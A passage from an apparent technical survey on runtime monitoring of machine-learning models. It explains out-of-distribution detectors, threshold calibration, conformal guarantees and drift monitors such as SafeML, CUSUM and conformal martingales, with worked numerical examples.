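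The error also depends on how complicated the image is. A dark road has little detail, so an autoencoder may copy it well even if the training images included no dark roads. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) corrects for this by multiplying the error by the ratio of the training images' average entropy to the new image's entropy. In nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes, the average was 5.364 bits, so an image with half that entropy would have its error doubled. The correction improved average detection on nuScenes and on a synthetic driving dataset, but worked less well on very bright images, such as some foggy ones.

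#### Likelihood

The most direct approach is to estimate the training distribution p(x) and flag inputs for which it is low. A generative model can do this. One common type predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, so that the probability of the whole image is a product of thousands of predictions. Because that product is tiny, the score uses logarithms:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) = −Σ log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

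A pixel value adds 1 bit to the score if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 8 bits if the model gave it 1/256. A high total means that the model gave low probabilities to many of the image's pixel values. But unfamiliar images can score lower than familiar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that a leading model rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on.

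### Reading the model's activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The final layer computes the label from the second-to-last layer's activations, which are often called features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 512 of them. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar features, so a detector can treat each input as a point in a 512-dimensional space and measure its distance from the points for the training inputs.

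An alarm from such a detector is harder to interpret than one from an input-side detector, because it may mean either that the input is new or that the model has processed an ordinary input badly. Dario and colleagues therefore group these methods with monitors of the model scope rather than with out-of-distribution detectors, and want researchers to judge them by whether they catch wrong answers.

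#### Mahalanobis distance

A simple way to check one neuron is to compute its z-score, the number of standard deviations between its current value and its average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them are within three standard deviations of the average. But checking each neuron separately can miss unusual combinations of values, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. If two neurons usually rise and fall together, an input that raises one and lowers the other is strange even if neither value is extreme.

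Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. For two neurons with z-scores a and b and a correlation of r, the squared distance is

(a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²).

If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 4.2 for an input at (2, 2) and 80 for an input at (2, −2). A detector that checked each feature's z-score separately would accept both inputs, because each value is only two standard deviations from its mean.

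Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector for classifiers. They run the training images through the model, average the features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together around their class centres. The detector stores only the centres and the matrix. For a new input with features f(x), the score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

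s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

If the features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve, and the curves all have the same shape, a high score means that the input has a low probability density under even the best-fitting class. Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption is plausible because a classifier built on such curves computes label probabilities with the same formula as an ordinary neural classifier. But many other feature distributions would give the same label probabilities, so the shared formula shows only that the assumption is compatible with an ordinary neural classifier.

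The full method adds two steps. It changes each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest centre, which tends to move familiar inputs more than novel ones, and it combines scores from several layers. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these steps raised the share of novel images detected from about 55% to 96%. Lee and colleagues learn a weight for each layer from validation examples. If those examples include the kind of novelty in the test, the detector has been tuned with information that won't be available in service. Lee and colleagues report that the method keeps its performance when they tune it without novel examples.

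#### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the bell-curve assumption on real features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and it failed a standard statistical test for every class. Their detector doesn't assume that the features follow a distribution of any particular shape. It stores the features of all the training images and measures the distance from a new input's features to the closest stored ones.

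The detector first divides each training image's list of features by its Euclidean length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). It does the same to the new input's features, computes their distance to every stored list, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. A high score means that fewer than k training images have features close to those of the input. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make anything similar look familiar.

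Sun and colleagues found that distances worked poorly without the division by length. They improved the results further by using a model trained to place images of the same class close together.

The method needs much more storage than Mahalanobis distance. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 512 features, the detector stores 25.6 million numbers, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs about 267,000 for ten class centres and a covariance matrix. Speed is less of a problem because, according to Sun and colleagues, approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

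#### The box monitor

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) store the range of each neuron's activations instead of distances. Their small example has two classes, here called A and B, and two monitored neurons. Four training inputs from class A produced the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The first neuron ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51, and these ranges form a rectangle, the box for class A. Five inputs from class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

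At runtime, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether the activations are inside the box for that class. Here are four new inputs, all of which the network labels A:

| Activations | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.47) | Accept | Inside A's box |
| (0.20, 0.40) | Reject | Outside both boxes |
| (0.02, 0.30) | Reject | Inside B's box, but the label is A |
| (0.31, 0.51) | Accept | In an empty corner of A's box |

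The last row shows that a box has the same weakness as separate z-scores. It ignores correlations between neurons, so it can include combinations of values that never occurred in training. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting each class's training points into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. They also tried adding diagonal limits on pairs of neurons. On a handwritten-digit test, ordinary boxes on four layers detected more novel digits with fewer false alarms than boxes with diagonal limits on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

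A box is stored as two numbers per neuron, however large the training set is. A box monitor never rejects an input used to build it, so developers can't use those inputs to estimate how often it will raise false alarms.

The basic result is yes or no, but a box can also give a graded score, which is the factor by which it would have to grow to contain the point. A's box is centred at (0.41, 0.48) and extends 0.11 either side on the first neuron and 0.03 on the second. The point (0.20, 0.40) is 1.9 times as far from the centre as the edge is on the first neuron and 2.7 times on the second, so its score is the larger of the two, 2.7. Developers can enlarge all boxes by a fixed percentage to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more novel inputs.

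Cheng and colleagues describe an even coarser method, which records only whether each neuron is on or off. The monitor stores every on-off pattern from the training data and flags any input that produces a new one. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, and no training set will contain most of them, so developers can choose to accept patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few neurons.

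#### Gradients and missing features

Some newer detectors use a model's gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. In *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), developers compute the average gradient for each class and store the main directions in which those averages vary. For a new input, the detector measures how much of that input's gradient lies along the stored directions.

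If the stored directions cover the first two of three dimensions, a gradient of (3, 4, 1) has a length of 5.1 and the part along those directions has a length of 5, so the ratio is 0.98. A gradient of (3, 4, 12) has the same part along them but a length of 13, so its ratio is 0.38. A low ratio is suspect because it means that the model's output for that input depends on the weights in a way that its outputs for familiar inputs do not. Real models have millions of weights, so Seleznova and colleagues can use only some of them to save time.

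*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking that expected features are present in the activations, whereas the methods above look for something unusual. Researchers first identify the internal features that a landing model uses to estimate position. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the output seems confident. This method depends on identifying the right features, which takes much more work than averaging activations.

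### Reading the model's output

#### Maximum softmax probability

A classifier's final layer produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l_1, …, l_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j).

The simplest output-based detector uses the largest of the classifier's output probabilities and treats a low value as suspect. It stores only a threshold. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives 0.99 for "cat", the detector accepts the input, and if it gives 0.55, the detector may reject it.

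However, this measures how strongly the network favors one known label over the others, and it can strongly favor one for a novel input too. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

#### Energy

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax throws away. In its simplest form it is

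E(x) = −log Σ_j e^(l_j),

where log is the natural logarithm. High energy is suspect.

Take one input with logits of (9, 2, 1) and another with logits of (4, −3, −4). For the first, the exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 8,113. For the second, they are about 54.60, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 54.67. The two scores are:

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
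| (9, 2, 1) | 8,103 / 8,113 ≈ 0.999 | −log 8,113 ≈ −9.0 |
| (4, −3, −4) | 54.60 / 54.67 ≈ 0.999 | −log 54.67 ≈ −4.0 |

The softmax probabilities match because the second set of logits is the first set with 5 subtracted from each. This subtraction divides every exponential in the numerator and denominator by e⁵, so the factor cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are 7 and 8 in both cases. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so a threshold of −6 would accept the first input and flag the second.

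Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a familiar image and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

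The usual training objective does not force a network to give familiar inputs low energy, although networks often do give them larger logits, which lowers their energy. The objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an input's logits would change its energy without affecting the objective. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy reflects how likely an input is.

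An older adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 3, the top probability for (9, 2, 1) falls from 0.999 to about 0.86. Cheng and colleagues found that this setting, with a cut-off of 0.6, filtered out many of the clothing pictures while still accepting most digits. Temperature scaling spreads out scores bunched near 1, but it doesn't restore the overall level of the logits, so (4, −3, −4) also gives 0.86.

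#### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers can also train several models on the same task from different random starting points and run all of them on each input. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but their answers on novel inputs depend more on chance, so they are more likely to differ.

The average of an ensemble's predictions doesn't show whether its models disagree. If every model gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the average is 50–50 because the picture is ambiguous to every model. If half the models give "cat" 100% and the other half give "dog" 100%, the average is still 50–50, but the models disagree completely. A common score distinguishes these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second.

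An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it trains only one network, then runs it several times with different neurons switched off at random. Both methods miss a novel input if all the predictions are the same wrong label.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that model-side methods in general don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distance measures whether the model's internal response is unusual, and softmax measures whether the model is uncertain which label to choose.

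### Training on sample novelties

A normal classifier never learns what to do with an input that has no correct label. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds this to its training. Developers collect a large, varied set of images that do not belong to any of the known classes, and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it sees one. The training objective is to minimise

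(average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs) + λ × (average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′) over sample novelties),

where y is the right label for x, K is the number of labels, and λ sets how much the second part counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

With three labels, giving each label equal probability on a sample novelty adds a penalty of about 1.10, the lowest possible. Giving them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% adds about 3.08. Training therefore discourages confident answers to inputs outside the known classes. At runtime, the detector still uses only the maximum softmax probability as its score.

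The method depends on whether training with sample novelties helps the detector flag other kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the sample novelties separate from the test ones and found that it often does. A house-number classifier trained with everyday photographs as its sample novelties became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs. The choice of samples matters, however. When the researchers used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised what the noise looked like and got no better at detecting other novelties.

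Liu and colleagues use the same idea with energy. They choose two limits and penalise the model whenever a familiar input has an energy above the lower limit or a sample novelty has one below the upper limit. If the limits are −20 and −5, for example, a familiar input at −18 and a sample novelty at −8 would both add a penalty. The penalties create a gap between the two groups where a threshold can be set.

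Both versions change the classifier, so developers have to retest its ordinary accuracy. They also lose some of novelty detection's original appeal, because someone has to choose examples of inputs the system might encounter.

### Borrowing features from a large pretrained model

A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from trucks may not learn the difference between a cat and a dog. If it doesn't, a detector that uses its features can't tell them apart either. One solution is to take the features from a different model trained on a much larger and more varied dataset.

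*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this approach for both images and text. A frozen pretrained model, meaning one that gets no further training, turns each input into one list of numbers called an embedding. For images, the model is usually a version of DINO, a family of image models from Meta, and the embedding is its summary of the whole picture. For text, the model is BERT or Qwen3, and the embedding is the average of the activations for all the word pieces.

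Developers run the familiar inputs through the model, then store the mean μ and covariance Σ of all their embeddings. With φ(x) as the embedding of a new input, the score is again a squared Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ).

The detector uses one centre for all the data instead of one per class, so it needs no labels. It can therefore also protect a model that has no classes, such as one that estimates a distance or a position. Although the detector contains a neural network, it is an input-side detector because it never uses the model it protects.

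Other recent work changes the pretrained model or the distance measure. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines four pretrained image models with five ways of estimating how densely the training embeddings fill the space around a new input. Low density makes the input suspect, whether the cause is bad weather or an unknown object. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six pretrained models without tuning them. DINOv2 with nearest neighbours detected novel inputs much better than the rest. Training DINOv2 further on the familiar data made detection worse on three of four novel datasets, perhaps because it removed distinctions that weren't needed to predict the familiar labels.

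Seleznova and colleagues found that the best kind of score depends on where the features come from. They compared classifiers of similar accuracy, some pretrained on broad data and others trained only on the task. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and their own method tended to do best with the pretrained classifiers. Energy and other scores based on unusual model behaviour were more competitive with classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregular behaviour that those scores rely on.

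A separate pretrained model adds computing time, which may be a problem on a small drone. It also can't flag familiar inputs that the protected model handles badly, such as a common traffic sign that the protected model never learned.

### Setting the threshold from familiar data

Scores from different detectors are on different scales, so an energy of −6 or a distance of 80 means little by itself. Developers usually set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. They compute scores for a set of familiar inputs, sort them, and place the threshold so that only that share of the scores is above it. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom, and ten inputs exceed it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives this rule for nearest-neighbour distances, with a target rate α that the user chooses.

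Developers should set the threshold using inputs they kept out of training. A model tends to fit its training examples unusually closely, and the box monitor, an extreme case, accepts all of them. A threshold based on training inputs would therefore be too strict and produce more false alarms in service than the developers expected. As with the uncertainty wrapper, the inputs also need to include rain, darkness and other permitted conditions about as often as they occur in operation.

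Papers commonly set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. This is convenient for comparing detectors but would cause too many false alarms in many systems. A detector with this threshold would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour on images from a camera that takes ten a second. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would still raise 36 an hour.

Papers define a related figure, FPR95 (short for "false positive rate at 95%"), in opposite ways, so the same value can describe very different detectors. Sun and colleagues use it for the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, which is a miss rate. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of novel ones, which is a false alarm rate.

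### What conformal p-values guarantee

A threshold set from a sample might be too low or too high by chance, but conformal p-values provide a precise guarantee about false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute them from any detector's scores.

Developers store the scores of n familiar inputs that they did not use to build the detector, called the calibration set. For a new input x, the p-value is

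p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A system that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 would flag this input.

A familiar input has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, and likewise for any other level. If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the ten highest is 10 in 1,000. This argument doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the detector to be accurate.

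The 1% bound depends on the new input and the calibration inputs being exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026) gives independent samples from a single distribution as the standard case. If developers calibrate a detector on summer images and use it in winter, the bound no longer applies, even if the model works well in snow.

The size of the calibration set limits how strict the alarm can be. With 99 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, so an alarm that requires p ≤ 0.001 would never go off. That threshold needs at least 999 calibration inputs.

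Another limitation, which Bates and colleagues point out, is that the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, and a real developer has only one. With 999 calibration inputs and an alarm at p ≤ 0.01, the false alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets. It will be above 1% for nearly half of them, and the developer can't tell from the scores whether theirs is one of them.

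To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, the developer could use a stricter threshold, set at the fifth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth. Bates and colleagues provide a stronger guarantee that holds for every threshold at once with a chosen confidence, so developers can adjust the threshold later without losing the guarantee. With this extra protection, the detector may catch fewer novel inputs.

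A hospital reviewing a day's scans may find it more useful to know what share of alarms are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for controlling that share, works with conformal p-values. Suppose five scans have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, and the hospital wants at most 10% of alarms to be false on average. The procedure compares the sorted values with limits of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three scans. The 10% is again an average over possible calibration sets. The method is better suited to batches than to use in a moving car, which has to act on each image as it arrives.

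None of these guarantees limits how many novel inputs the detector misses. The calibration set contains only familiar inputs, so it can't show how novel ones will score. A detector that gave every input a random score would still produce valid p-values. With an alarm at p ≤ 0.01, it would flag about 1% of familiar inputs and miss about 99% of novel ones.

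## How can a monitor tell that a stream of inputs has changed?

Some changes are visible only across many inputs. The factory model described earlier is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one, so if customers start ordering red and the mix changes from 80% blue to 80% red, its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. A novelty detector that examines one part at a time would raise no alarm, because the training data had plenty of red parts. A monitor that examines whole batches can easily detect the change, because a batch of 100 would almost never contain 80 red parts by chance if the usual share were 20%. Hodge and colleagues likewise look for trends within sets of samples, as well as for odd individual samples.

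Recent history also matters because a model that keeps failing is more dangerous than one that fails once. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, point out that safety engineers design systems so that no single failure can cause an accident. If the model keeps failing for a while, however, another component may fail during the same period. Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor for the recent past alongside one for the present, but they have results only for the present.

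### Comparing recent inputs with reference data

A stream monitor compares a window of the most recent inputs with reference data, usually a sample of the training set. It reduces each input to one or more numbers, such as brightness or a novelty score, and measures how much those numbers differ between the two.

The usual tool is the empirical cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of values that are at most x. Suppose the reference values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the window contains 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. At x = 2, F is 0.4 for the reference data and 0 for the window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest such gap,

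D = max_x |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|,

which is 0.4 here. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves. It is 2 in this example, because every value has moved by 2. If the window contained 51 to 55 instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 50, but the KS distance would be 1, the same as for a window of 6 to 10. Two other common measures, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling, add up squared gaps, and Anderson–Darling gives more weight to the extremes.

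Researchers at the University of Hull, Fraunhofer IESE and elsewhere developed SafeML, which uses these distances to monitor a model. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Before deployment, developers store the cumulative distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, the monitor collects inputs until the window is full, groups them by predicted class, and computes their distances from the stored distributions. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's predictions. If it is slightly above, the system can wait for more data, and if it is far above, an operator can take over. The method assumes that the developers started with comprehensive and representative data, as Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* states.

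Early work on SafeML left the window size and the threshold to the user. Farhad and colleagues choose the window size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference reliably. For a model trained on simulated driving, the analysis gave 91 frames, which they increased by about 30% to 120. They first set the threshold to the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the model got wrong, then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and count the correct and false alarms at each step.

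Inputs that the model got wrong were further from the training data, with an average KS distance of 0.083 against 0.019 for inputs it got right. But the test of the alarm was easy, because it compared windows in which the model was right 80% of the time with windows in which it was always wrong, and left out everything in between. Even so, SafeML separated the two kinds of window much less well for the simulated dangerous driver than for the moderate one.

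### From distance to expected error

A yes-or-no verdict discards information that the rest of the system could use. For example, a car might accept less risk from its pedestrian detector near a school, and an uncertainty wrapper can use a number better than a verdict. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts the distance into an expected error rate.

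They begin with labelled images, some of them deliberately degraded, and assemble batches in which the share of wrong answers rises from none to all. For each batch they measure the distance d from the training data, then fit a curve through the results:

u(d) = a·d² + b·d + c.

The output u is the expected share of wrong answers in the window. It is 0 for any distance below the smallest in the calibration batches and 1 for any distance above the largest.

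They tested this on German traffic signs with windows of 50 images. Raw pixels separated good and degraded images poorly, so they took 100 features from the classifier's last layer, compressed them to 11, and averaged the distances over those. They calibrated the curve on images with artificial fog and frost, then tried it on other images with the same and different kinds of degradation. The monitor rejected a window if u was above 0.5. In the table, a bad window is one in which the classifier got more than half of the images wrong:

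| Degradation in the test | KS: bad windows caught | KS: false alarms | Wasserstein: bad windows caught | Wasserstein: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 11 of 12 | 0 | 7 of 9 | 7 |
| Frost and snow | 7 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 | 13 |
| Two kinds of blur | 8 of 8 | 5 | 8 of 8 | 8 |

Each row should have the same number of bad windows for both distances, so some of the reported counts must be wrong. The test was also small. Still, between 38% and 65% of alarms were false when the degradation differed from that in the calibration images, probably because a curve fitted to fog and frost doesn't hold for blur, which may move the features just as far while causing fewer mistakes.

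Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* repeats the exercise with 1,500 calibration batches. In ten sample batches of traffic signs, the estimate was between 0 and 0.11. For photographs of house numbers, it was between 0.88 and 1, which is about right, since a traffic-sign classifier has no correct label for a house number. The post also covers a person detector trained on everyday photographs, for which street scenes from another dataset got an estimate of about 0.44. This shows that the two datasets differ, but it isn't a failure rate, and the post doesn't report how many people the detector missed in the street scenes.

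Some later work has returned to the yes-or-no verdict. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues feed it into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, for vehicles that follow a leader in convoy. In one simulated case where speed and distance were normal, a SafeML alarm raised the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%, which was enough to switch the vehicle to a more cautious mode.

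Their monitor compares the pixels of a single image with those of the training images for the predicted sign, so it can't detect a change in the mix of inputs. It also raised alarms on some images that the classifier got right. They tested the monitor mainly on misclassified images, so the study gives no useful false alarm rate. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the approach to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

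### Delay and sensitivity

A larger window can reveal smaller changes but takes longer to fill. The two-sample KS test shows how much longer. When the window and the reference sample each have n independent values from the same distribution, their distance exceeds

1.36 × √(2/n)

only about 5% of the time. This critical distance is 0.27 for 50 inputs and 0.09 for 500. If a new kind of input always scores higher than the familiar ones, the KS distance will be roughly its share of the window. The smaller window can therefore detect a new kind that makes up about 27% of the stream, and the larger one about 9%. Detecting a share of 1% would take about 37,000 inputs in each sample.

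The table below gives approximate delays for a monitor that receives ten images a second and updates its window with each one. After a change, the window contains both old and new inputs, so the distance grows gradually. The delays do not include the effect of random variation.

| Window | Critical distance | Time to fill | Delay if D would reach 0.3 | Delay if D would reach 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
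| 50 | 0.27 | 5 seconds | 45 images | Usually missed |
| 500 | 0.09 | 50 seconds | 143 images | 215 images |

The small window detects large changes sooner, so a system may need both a small and a large window. A larger reference sample also helps, without adding delay. If the sample is much larger than the window, the critical distance falls to about 0.19 for the small window and 0.06 for the large one.

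Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied a KS monitor to classifiers that rate prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe. With a window of 100, it detected a change after about 40 prompts on average. The changes were drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a subtle change would probably take longer to detect.

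### Control charts

A monitor can also detect a small change by adding up deviations over time. Manufacturers have long done this with control charts, which track whether a process is drifting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, applied two kinds of control chart to medical images.

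A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when a day's average is more than three standard deviations from normal. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ − k).

Here x_i is the value for day i, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the total S_i passes a limit h. A second total tracks downward changes. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h.

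Suppose the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there. If daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, CUSUM takes about 8 days on average to raise an alarm, while a three-sigma chart takes about 44. CUSUM also raises more false alarms, about one every 168 days compared with one every 370 for the three-sigma chart.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT slices a day with a model meant for horizontal slices. Slices in other orientations made up 0–1% of the stream in the first month and 3–5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 37, but the readings for the following days were back within its limits, so a user might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke.

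The developers had trained the underlying network on labelled examples of both the right and wrong orientations, so this was not a test of unforeseen inputs. An autoencoder trained without those labels recognised at most 1.4% of the wrong slices individually. A test on chest X-rays is better evidence, because that network had learned only to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones. When the share of other kinds of image rose to 2–4%, CUSUM detected the change after one day. It also quickly detected a rise in children's X-rays among adult ones, but it had raised several false alarms before the change. Some of the patients counted as children were as old as 18, and their X-rays looked much like those of adults.

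### Repeated tests and false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate of a KS test applies to a single test, but a monitor runs many. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter level for each test delays the first false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 unchanged streams, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maximums. The monitor then raised a false alarm on 2% to 9.5% of new unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. This calibration holds only for streams of similar length and content. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

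Conformal test martingales can limit the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the inputs have changed. For each new input, the monitor computes a conformal p-value from the rank of its novelty score among the earlier scores. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

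A simple bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − p, where p is the p-value. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If a change makes small p-values common, the money grows quickly. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn 1 unit into about 125.

Ville's inequality states that, if nothing has changed, a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. For example, if many such bettors each stop on reaching 100, their average wealth must stay at 1 because the bets are fair. If more than 1% of them reached 100, the average would be above 1. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. CUSUM's usual guarantee is weaker because it concerns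 the average time to a false alarm, so a false alarm can still be certain to happen eventually.

After a change, the basic martingale gradually comes to treat the new conditions as normal, because new inputs join the pool that the monitor uses to rank later ones. A fixed reference sample prevents this, but its p-values may be slightly biased, and bets could gain from that bias even if nothing had changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a recent solution that deducts an amount from every bet. With 500 reference inputs and 95% confidence in the reference sample, a bet gains only when the p-value differs from one half by more than about 0.06.

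They also address changes that come late. A bettor who loses money during a long quiet period has to win it back before the alarm can go off. Their detector divides the starting money among many bettors who begin at different times, so that one of them starts just after the change. When a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, the detector raised the alarm two to five times faster than earlier martingales. They prove that some extra delay is unavoidable, but it grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time, roughly doubling when the wait increases from a thousand inputs to a million.

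### Correlated video frames

The KS formula assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The 120 frames in SafeML's driving test covered only four seconds. If each frame has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 120 frames provide about as much information about an average as three independent ones:

120 × (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 3.

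When a car spends four seconds in a tunnel, the monitor's window fills with 120 dark images. A KS test that treats these images as independent samples will almost certainly raise an alarm, even if the training data include many tunnels. Martingales have the same problem, because a run of similar dark images can produce a run of small p-values.

One remedy is to sample frames less often, but collecting 50 frames at one every five seconds takes over four minutes. Another is to set the threshold using four-second stretches of ordinary driving, so that it reflects their normal variation. The second remedy is harder to apply to the uncertainty estimate, which needs calibration batches with every error rate from 0 to 1. Farhad and colleagues can assemble these batches by shuffling separate images, but they acknowledge that real sequences may not cover the whole range.

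### Harmful and harmless changes

A monitor can correctly detect that the inputs have changed and still raise a useless alarm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model may do better, because their risk is low and easy to predict. If the hospital sees more patients older than those in the training data, the model may fail. A standard martingale that tracks patients' ages can raise an alarm in both cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead defines a harmful change as an excessive rise in the model's average error or other loss.

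Measuring that rise directly requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses disagreement between predictions instead. The model's last layer can generate many slightly different versions of its predictions, which mostly agree on familiar inputs, as the members of an ensemble do.

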